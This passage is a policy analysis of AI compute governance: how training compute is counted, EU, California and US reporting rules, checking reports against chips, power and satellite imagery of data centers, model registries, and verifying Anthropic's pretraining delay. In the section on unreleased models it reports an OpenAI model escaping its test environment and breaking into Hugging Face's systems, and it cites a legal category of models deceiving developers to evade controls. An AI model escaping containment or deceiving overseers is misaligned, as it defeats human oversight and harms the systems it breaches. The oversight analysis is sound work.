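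### What the formula leaves out

The formula was made for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers do much more than this. They run experiments before the main run, use models to write "synthetic" training data, and afterwards use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained on how well it scored.

If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and its developer trains it on the best 10, both steps use computation. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. The total is therefore 2 × 100 + 6 × 10 = 260 units of work, but the formula gives only 60 when applied to the 10 chosen answers.

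The laws count some of this extra work. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 also include the computing power used to generate synthetic data, even for answers the developer threw away, unless the data is public. They exclude safety tests and experiments run only to inform the staff. When a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, the guidelines also exclude the large model's original training, so the smaller model's reported figure can be modest even though much of its ability comes from a far bigger run.

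The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the EU threshold. Errors of this size hardly matter for a model like Llama 3.1, but they matter for a developer that aims to stay just below the threshold.

### Who has to report, and to whom

| | US executive order (2023) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
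|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Who reports | Companies developing such a model or planning to | Companies that put such a model on the EU market | Developers of such models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What | Training plans, security, safety-test results | That the model meets the threshold; later, serious incidents | Safety framework, release report, risks from internal use, serious incidents |
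| When | Continuously | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold | At release; every three months for internal use; within 15 days for incidents |
| To whom | Commerce Department | The Commission's AI Office | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | None in the order itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

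The EU notification is the closest to a true report of a training run. It can arrive during training, because under the guidelines developers should notify the AI Office once they know a model will cross the threshold. Developers must also keep records of how they estimated the compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model is not capable enough to pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

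A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 10^25 operations to modify Llama, enough to trigger the EU threshold for a new model, and probably not have to notify anyone.

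California's law uses compute only to decide which developers it covers. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what a developer must publish when it releases a model, including the release date, the intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. California can learn from these reports that a model is dangerous, but the list doesn't require developers to disclose how much compute or how many chips they used, or when training began.

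The penalties also differ. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, while California's attorney general could seek at most $1 million per violation, and only from a large developer. For the biggest companies, the bad publicity would matter much more than the California fine.

More state laws are on the way. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the EU's enforcement, mentions an Illinois measure under which developing a model, not only releasing it, triggers regulation.

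### What governments have received so far

The American order produced little that outsiders can judge. The Biden White House said in January 2024 that it was making developers report to the Commerce Department, but the reports were confidential. That September the department proposed to collect them every quarter. President Trump revoked the order before the department issued a final rule.

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose a systemic risk. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,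 and that the Commission did not publish the full list.

The Commission also does not seem to have published how many companies have notified it that they crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. WilmerHale wrote in July 2025 that a significant number already had models above it. Some of those companies have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1.

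From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of safety incidents, without naming the companies. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders will therefore learn roughly how many incidents developers reported, but won't be able to tell whether a company left one out.

No federal law yet overrides these state duties, though SB 53 would give way to one that did. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a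 safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft would go further by letting the federal government stop unsafe models and by overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither draft appears to have become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The White House has also put pressure on states directly. In Utah, a bill on the most advanced models died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Such pressure can stop a new state law, but it doesn't suspend California's existing law.

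### Models that nobody outside has used

Unlike a chip count or a cloud bill, a developer's report can show what a model is for, if the developer is honest, and can include safety test results. Its value to a government depends largely on when it arrives. California's release report may come months after training ends, when the company's own staff have long been using the model.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu writes that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue. If a government had been notified that the model's training had passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations, it would have known that the model existed and perhaps whom to call, but the notice would not have revealed those communications.

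California's duty to report incidents might not have helped either. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require harm: injury or death after someone gains access to a model's parameters, injury or death after the developer loses control of the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody would count only if it fit the fourth description, and a company's lawyers could easily argue that it does not.

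Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover such a model. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu concludes that a developer may therefore have no obligations for a model it has not released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume this. The Act's preamble partly supports her, because it exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products would be hard to fit into that exemption, but the answer is less clear for a model still in testing.

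The European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The clearest reporting duty for unreleased models is still California's, which requires large developers to submit a summary every three months even if they never sell the model. But the summary covers only the developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk, and they may propose a different schedule.

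### Checking a report against chips and electricity

All these reports are self-declarations. A regulator can check one against the hardware by calculating the most computation the chips could have done, as it would from a cloud bill, and multiplying that by the share of top speed they achieved.

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 H100 chips. At that scale, each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 41% of its top speed. Together they did 6.6 × 10^18 a second, so the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have taken about 67 days. At their rated maximum of 700 watts each, the chips would draw 11.5 megawatts in total and use about 18 gigawatt-hours over the 67 days, not counting cooling and other equipment.

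Suppose Meta had reported only 10^25 operations, but a chip registry and a power bill showed the same chips at work for the same 67 days. The report would imply that the chips ran at only 11% of their top speed, well below the 38% to 43% that Meta published for the run. The regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been doing.

There may be an innocent reason why a developer's reported runs don't account for all its computing power. Meta used about 16,000 of the roughly 24,000 chips in its cluster, which left some 8,000 free for other work. Failed runs, experiments and answering users' questions also take up chips and power. Comparing reports with computing power can reveal a gap, but it can't show that the unreported computing power was used for a secret model.

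The check is weakest for the largest companies. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five biggest owners of AI chips, including Meta, held an average of about 3 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would do 10^26 operations in less than a day. No company could use all its chips for one run, but an unreported run could easily go unnoticed in a year's total computing. The check would be much stronger for a developer with 20,000 chips in one building.

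Regulators could get around this by asking for each cluster's job records. Meta assigns its training jobs through a central scheduling program, so it should be able to say which job each chip was working on at any hour. An auditor could require the chip-hours for all jobs to add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, then pick some jobs and ask to see the results. The auditor could also compare repair records. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips during Llama 3.1's training, and a chip registry that recorded replacements should show a similar number. Forging all these records so that they agreed would take a lot of work.

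No government is now well placed to check developers' compute reports against records of where the chips are. The EU can demand a developer's compute estimate, but it has no register of the chips, most of which are in the United States. California collects neither compute estimates nor chip records. American export officials know where many chips went, but since January 2025 developers have had no federal duty to report their training runs. An agreement to share a few numbers would supply much of the missing information, though a company would reasonably object to sending its complete job records to several governments, because those records would reveal its research plans.

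Employees can also act as a check. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, and large companies must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The engineers who run the chips may not count as such staff, but California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. The state may also improve the threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition of a "frontier model", and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the definition covers.

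### Registering models as well as runs

After a training run ends, the model may stay in use for years, and its developer may keep changing it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that each country keep a central database of its most advanced models. Developers would register each model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year.

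A registry entry would give the number of parameters, the compute used for training and any retraining, the amount and origin of the data, and the type of hardware. It would also describe the model's functions, its test results and how well the developer protects it from theft. That is considerably more than a notice that a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer already has most of it on file. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, the government would register the model without having to approve it.

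Reporting large training runs has been compared with registration rules in other industries. The EU makes companies register chemicals that they produce or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and American food plants and drug makers have to register too. The comparison is a fair response to the charge that registration is an extraordinary burden. It gives less reason to expect accurate reports, because an inspector can test a chemical far more easily than confirm how many tokens a model was trained on.

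The best part of the proposal is its enforcement. Besides fining developers a percentage of turnover, the government would require other companies to use only registered models. A bank buying access to a model would check the database first, so a developer that didn't register would lose customers before any regulator opened a case. A registry could also classify models by what they can do, so it would depend less on a compute threshold that may stop being meaningful as training becomes more efficient.

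But that pressure works only on models that have customers. A company that trains a model for its own use would have no reason to register it, and McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before release. The buyers' duty would also be hard to enforce on individuals who download a model and run it on their own machines.

For these reasons a registry would be a poor substitute for reports of training runs, but it would work well alongside them. A government could open a model's entry when the developer starts a run that it expects to cross the threshold. The entry would at first need only the planned compute, the location and the expected end date. During the run, the government could compare the planned compute with the chips and electricity in use. The developer would add the test results before anyone, including its own staff, used the model widely.

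## What can satellites and energy data show about a rival's AI data centers?

A government can make companies under its own laws register chips, identify customers and report training runs, but it can't make a rival's companies do so. Large data centers are easy to see from above, though, and companies sell satellite images of almost any place. The computers inside turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits around the building or on its roof. An analyst who measures that equipment can estimate the site's electrical power and, with less certainty, its AI computing capacity.

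Epoch AI, the research group behind the smuggling estimates, does this for a public database that now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electricity that reaches the computers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It covered 15% a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

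### Finding the buildings

The search usually starts with a newspaper report, a company announcement or a social media post. The *New York Times*, for example, reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch's analysts searched the county on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

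Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers from above, so analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of diesel backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Substations in China often have a roof, but cables still come out of the building. A large hall with nothing around it but trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) says analysts probably can't find data centers from images alone, because many of the buildings are too generic. Epoch's experience mostly supports this. Its analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident, but they were already searching an Ohio business park for a Meta site. Tips about where to look are harder to get in a country where the press and local governments publish less.

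### From fans to chips

Once they have a site, Epoch's analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, which is sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate comes from a statistical model that Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The site's IT power follows:

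$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \cdot q}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of cooling units, *q* is the heat each can remove, and *k* corrects for heat that comes from lights and power supplies instead of computers.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site happens to list the water flow through the towers, 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

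$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The building's IT power is somewhat lower, because the towers also remove the other heat.

To compare a site with its permits or grid connection, Epoch needs the total power, including cooling. Unless it has better information about the site, it estimates this by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, which run efficient buildings, and by 1.4 for everyone else.

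The last step converts power into chips:

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{s \times 1.14}$$

*N* is the number of chips, and *s* is a server's power divided by the number of chips in it. The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The first part of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI division, had 239 MW of IT power. Its servers need about 1.9 kilowatts (kW) per chip, so the formula gives around 110,000 chips. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the total is roughly 278,000 H100-equivalents.

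Epoch learned which chips were in Colossus 2 from the company's stock market filing. Usually it has to infer a building's chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, if Microsoft was mostly receiving Nvidia's B200 chips in early 2025, Epoch assumes that a Microsoft building opened in the second quarter contains B200s.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, but Epoch has found smaller errors in practice. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same cases. A further analysis gives a better guide. It found that the estimate was within a factor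 of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between about 70 and 140 MW.

An analyst who mistakes one kind of cooling for another can be much further off. Epoch at first mistook the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The error was obvious only because the estimate was so implausible, and an estimate of 300 megawatts instead of 150 might have gone unnoticed.

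### Permits, power records and heat

Epoch therefore looks for other evidence about the same site. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

American permits are particularly useful. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there will be and how powerful they are. Owners often size their backup power to match the site's peak demand, although this is less true of the largest new sites. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which photographs can't show before construction starts.

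Grid operators and utilities also publish some figures. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has reported large new connections, many of them for data centers. These records can miss sites that generate their own electricity. SpaceX runs gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, so the Memphis utility's records don't cover all its power. But the turbines provide another way to check the site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in June 2026 that the turbines could support about 900 MW of IT power and that the cooling could support about 850 MW, while SpaceX's filing implied 946 MW. These three figures agree to within about 11%, which is good evidence that the total is right.

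Power capacity is only an upper limit on use. AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of it on average, because some chips sit idle or need maintenance. The utility's meter would show actual use, but a rival's utility is unlikely to share that data.

Thermal satellites can partly fill that gap. SatVu, a London company that sells heat images, says one of its images shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards at an American site were active and which were dormant. SatVu launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Each pixel covers about 3.5 metres, so its images should be sharp enough to distinguish a working building from an empty one, but not to measure a single fan. Epoch sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones, which give more detail, but flying a drone over a rival's data center would require permission.

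The site in SatVu's demonstration image was a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. A bitcoin mine gives off heat in the same way as a data center training a language model, so a thermal image can confirm that a known AI site is running, but it can't show that an unknown hot building is an AI site.

### Two tests of companies' claims

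Announcements are the easiest evidence to get about a data center, so a rival might rely on them. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcements for one site in the United Arab Emirates with satellite images.

Khazna, an Emirati company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center at Ajman. A free image taken the day before by one of Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites shows the outline of the site and the start of a road, so the claim was true. On 21 April 2025 a press release reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished. An image from 22 August shows that part of the main building was still bare foundation, so the builders cannot have caught up in the 18 days before the press release. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

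The schedule also slipped. Khazna first said the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for the "initial project phase". Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from plan to opening, so the first date was unlikely from the start. Anyone relying on it would have counted 100 MW of new capacity more than a year too early.

The second case is the original Colossus in Memphis, a separate site from Colossus 2. In 2024 its owner, xAI, got permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the federation. On 31 March 2025 campaigners in an aeroplane photographed 35 turbines at the site. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs exposed the violation, but the October image suggests that a satellite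 could have revealed it too.

The site's power was harder to pin down. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, enough for 200,000 to 500,000 homes drawing a kilowatt each. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but an analyst with only the cooling estimates couldn't have told which end was closer to the truth. The substations gave a closer figure. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 MW, and a third was about the same size as the larger one, which suggests a total of a little over 300 MW. But this method relied on the utility publishing those capacities, which a foreign analyst can't count on. The study's author had helped build Epoch's database, so the study's favourable view of the cooling method isn't independent.

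Both cases support the study's conclusion that images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site. A building under construction changes every few weeks, and its foundations may even show how many rows of servers the owner plans to install, which the roof later hides. Once the site opens, images show little activity other than cars in the car park.

Construction is also slow enough to give a rival useful warning. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The site then had less than a fifth of that capacity. Epoch AI now estimates it at 1,475,000, close to the forecast, but both figures are Epoch's own, so the forecast has not been checked fully independently.

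### Huawei's site at Horinger

China is a much harder test. The best public case is a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has been building since October 2023. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Epoch's evidence about the campus in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the neighbouring roof has no visible cooling. Buildings in the south and west zones have many more cooling units. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, and so need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the north zone probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. An estimate based only on floor area would have badly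 overestimated the site's AI capacity.

That left four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. The analysts checked the images for small signs that the buildings were running. In March 2026, water vapour hung over cooling towers at one building. On several dates, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear because a satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart and a turning blade moves between them. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs.

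Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November, puts the site's current IT power at 170 MW. The fourth building accounts for part of the drop from 286 MW. Most of the rest comes from Epoch's assumption that only about 76% of Huawei's server racks are in use, the share reported for the surrounding district. Satellite images can't show which racks are empty. If Huawei's buildings are fuller than its neighbours', the estimate is too low.

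Chinese official sources help with the timing. A local government announced that the fourth building had passed its completion filing around 23 September, and Epoch expects it to start up later in December. A sixth building is under construction and may open in early 2028.

Epoch then estimated what was inside. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye calculated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, using estimates of Huawei's chip sales and an assumed four months between sale and use. The 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed. Together, the chips equal 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

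They compared this with Epoch's estimate at the time of 1,112,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, which made Horinger about 7% as large. Even the top of the range for Horinger would be only 13%. Colossus 2 has grown since, and Horinger is about 5.5% of its latest estimated size.

### The same power, different compute

The gap in electricity is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Horinger has 18% of the IT power that Colossus 2 had in June but only 7% of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less work for each watt. Other companies' chips fall in between, as these figures from Epoch AI and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* show:

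| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (June 2026) | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

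A data center measured at 100 MW could therefore hold either 48,000 or 118,000 H100-equivalents. Even American sites can rank differently by power than by compute. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, although New Carlisle had 26% less compute.

The Horinger ratio depends partly on which chips Epoch assumed were inside when it calculated the compute. If Nvidia's newest chips filled the same three buildings, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of Epoch's range. That is very unlikely on a campus that Huawei built for its own products, but it is a serious possibility at other Chinese sites, given how many chips smugglers have brought in. An analyst who doesn't know whose chips are inside a Chinese data center could misjudge its compute by a factor of two and a half, before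 allowing for any error in the cooling estimate.

The ratio of power to computing capacity will also change. Epoch expects the sixth building at Horinger to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kW for each. Nvidia's customers get more computation per watt with almost every new generation of chips. A government that tracked only electricity would therefore overestimate the growth of China's computing capacity relative to America's.

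### Users, workloads and smaller sites

Satellite images don't show who is using a data center. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX's AI division, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too, which Epoch knows because the companies announced it. Many other such arrangements are secret. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha data center, for example, but marks this as speculative. Neither images nor cloud bills show what the chips are computing.

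Satellite images of some data centers show little even about their size. Epoch's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but many of these buildings are already standing.

Sites below about 100 MW are easy to miss because they attract less press and some are in ordinary commercial buildings in cities. Epoch acknowledges that together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing power. This gap matters especially for China. Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that the country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Horinger now holds at most 4% of that. After a broad search of China's main data center regions, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely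 to match or slightly exceed it, one of them also Huawei's. Most of China's AI chips must therefore be missing from Epoch's public database, either because they are in smaller data centers or because they are in large ones that Epoch has not found.

Chinese officials can track American data centers more easily than American officials can track Chinese ones. American sites appear in air permits, utility announcements, tax agreements and stock market filings, and journalists actively look for them. This is also why most of the data centers in Epoch's database are American.

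Satellite images are cheap and probably less scarce than analysts with the skill to interpret them. A recent high-resolution image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and Epoch used seven for Horinger, a site it values at $6.4 billion. Clouds and smoke can delay an image, especially in wet regions, but the delay matters little when a building takes two years to finish.

### Buildings or chips?

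In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, and that the effort would be better spent elsewhere. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, analysts can't easily tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The federation replies that images can still verify construction and give broad estimates of capacity.

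Two years of work have weakened the objection about power consumption. Epoch can now usually estimate a large site's power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, but not how much of that capacity the owner uses from day to day. The objection about chip type still holds. At Horinger, the chip type came from Huawei's documents and sales estimates. Without them, the images would have supported little more than an estimate of the site's power in megawatts.

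Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make a more general argument for tracking chips instead of buildings. A powerful state that wanted to break an agreement it had signed to limit AI might not need one huge data center, because developers may be able to train a model across many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably detect clusters of that size from their power use or cooling.

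They also point out that chips are closer to what a government wants to control. When they wrote, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who started with buildings would visit many that have no AI chips, including some that run a government's secret networks, and states would resist this. Chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so a government could count them as they leave the production line. And since chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, a power threshold that catches a dangerous site today would in a few years catch only sites with much more computing power.

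This argument is convincing for a state that is cheating, but less so for developers in a race. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect that, without restrictions, developers will do their largest training runs in a few big data centers. Big sites suit a company that wants the best model as soon as possible, and it has no reason to pay extra to make them inconspicuous. So surveys of buildings work best against a rival that isn't trying to hide them.

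Chip tracking has a different weakness, since it depends on someone supplying the records. The United States could get them from Nvidia but not from Huawei, and it can't follow Nvidia chips smuggled into China. For Chinese-made chips, satellite images of the buildings may be the only evidence of location that outsiders can collect without anyone's cooperation.

Scher and Thiergart recommend that states monitor both, with more reliance on chips. Epoch's work shows a practical reason to combine them. It calculated its 46% coverage figure by comparing the chips at known sites with the total it thinks manufacturers have sold. Without the sales figures, Epoch couldn't say how much its map was missing. The same comparison works for one company. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger accounts for some 11% of them. An analyst can then check how many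 of the rest are at other Huawei sites. If the largest known sites together accounted for only a third of the chips, the analyst would have reason to look for more buildings or question the sales estimate.

### What intelligence agencies can add

Besides commercial images, governments can use their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the United States secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power, but doesn't know whether it does. The article argues that Washington can't find out how Chinese companies use their computing power without information about cloud customers.

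That is true of rented chips abroad. Inside China, an informant or an intercepted purchase order could reveal which chips a building holds, who uses them and what for, none of which satellite images can establish. One reliable invoice for Horinger would narrow Epoch's range more than many further photographs would. A sharper spy satellite would add less, because commercial images are already detailed enough to count cooling fans.

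Agencies also have some advantages in counting chips. American officials can see export licences and ask Nvidia for its sales records, while Epoch has to reconstruct both from public sources. To count Huawei's production, agencies would need sources inside China, and outsiders cannot judge how good those sources are.

Secret evidence is harder to use than public evidence. If a government publishes an intercepted message, its rival learns which channel to close, and other countries have little reason to believe an accusation they can't check. Commercial satellite images avoid both problems. If an informant names a site, the government can buy an ordinary picture of it and publish that without revealing the informant. The picture can prove that a large data center exists and uses a lot of power, but it can't show what the chips inside are doing. If the accusation is about that, the government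 will still have to decide whether to expose its source.

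## Does tracking help when one company or country pauses alone?

A company that delays its own training has to convince outsiders that the delay is real. A country that orders developers in its jurisdiction to pause has the harder job of making them obey, noticing if they move their work abroad, and finding out whether its rivals are catching up.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic is in the middle of such a delay. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the model's parameters against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision.

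Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and may extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its smaller-scale research continues.

A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone outside Anthropic could check the pause. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway.

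Chip and power records can't show whether a company has really delayed a large training run. A registry would list the same chips under Amazon, Google and SpaceX before and during the delay. Cloud bills and electricity use might hardly change either, because the company could use the chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and paying customers instead. Job records, which show what each chip was working on, would at least reveal whether a large pretraining run had started.

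Even those records would not prove that Anthropic had delayed anything, because they would not show its original plan. A government would have that evidence if it opened a file for each large run in advance, with the expected start date, but no current law requires this. A notice to the EU's AI Office early next year would be consistent with Anthropic's account, but equally consistent with the company having always planned to start in January.

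The 14-day wait would be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a "hash", a short code computed from the model's exact parameters. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests until the waiting period ended. Any change to the parameters changes the code, so the auditor could later confirm that the version in use was the one on file. The developer would have a reason to file promptly, because the waiting period would start only then. But the auditor couldn't tell from the code whether researchers had used the model during the wait, and would need usage logs or somebody inside the company to find out.

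Anthropic may already have such a person. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They could read the job records and the old schedule, and see which model the researchers were using. Their reports would be better evidence than any power reading, provided Anthropic couldn't choose what they publish.

### What the delay buys

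Anthropic set no limit on its smaller-scale research, and that may matter more than the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated the delay using its model of how AI speeds up AI development. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The simulation delayed only the pretraining run, while other research continued. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

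The same group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The comparison favours the wait because it would recur with each new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

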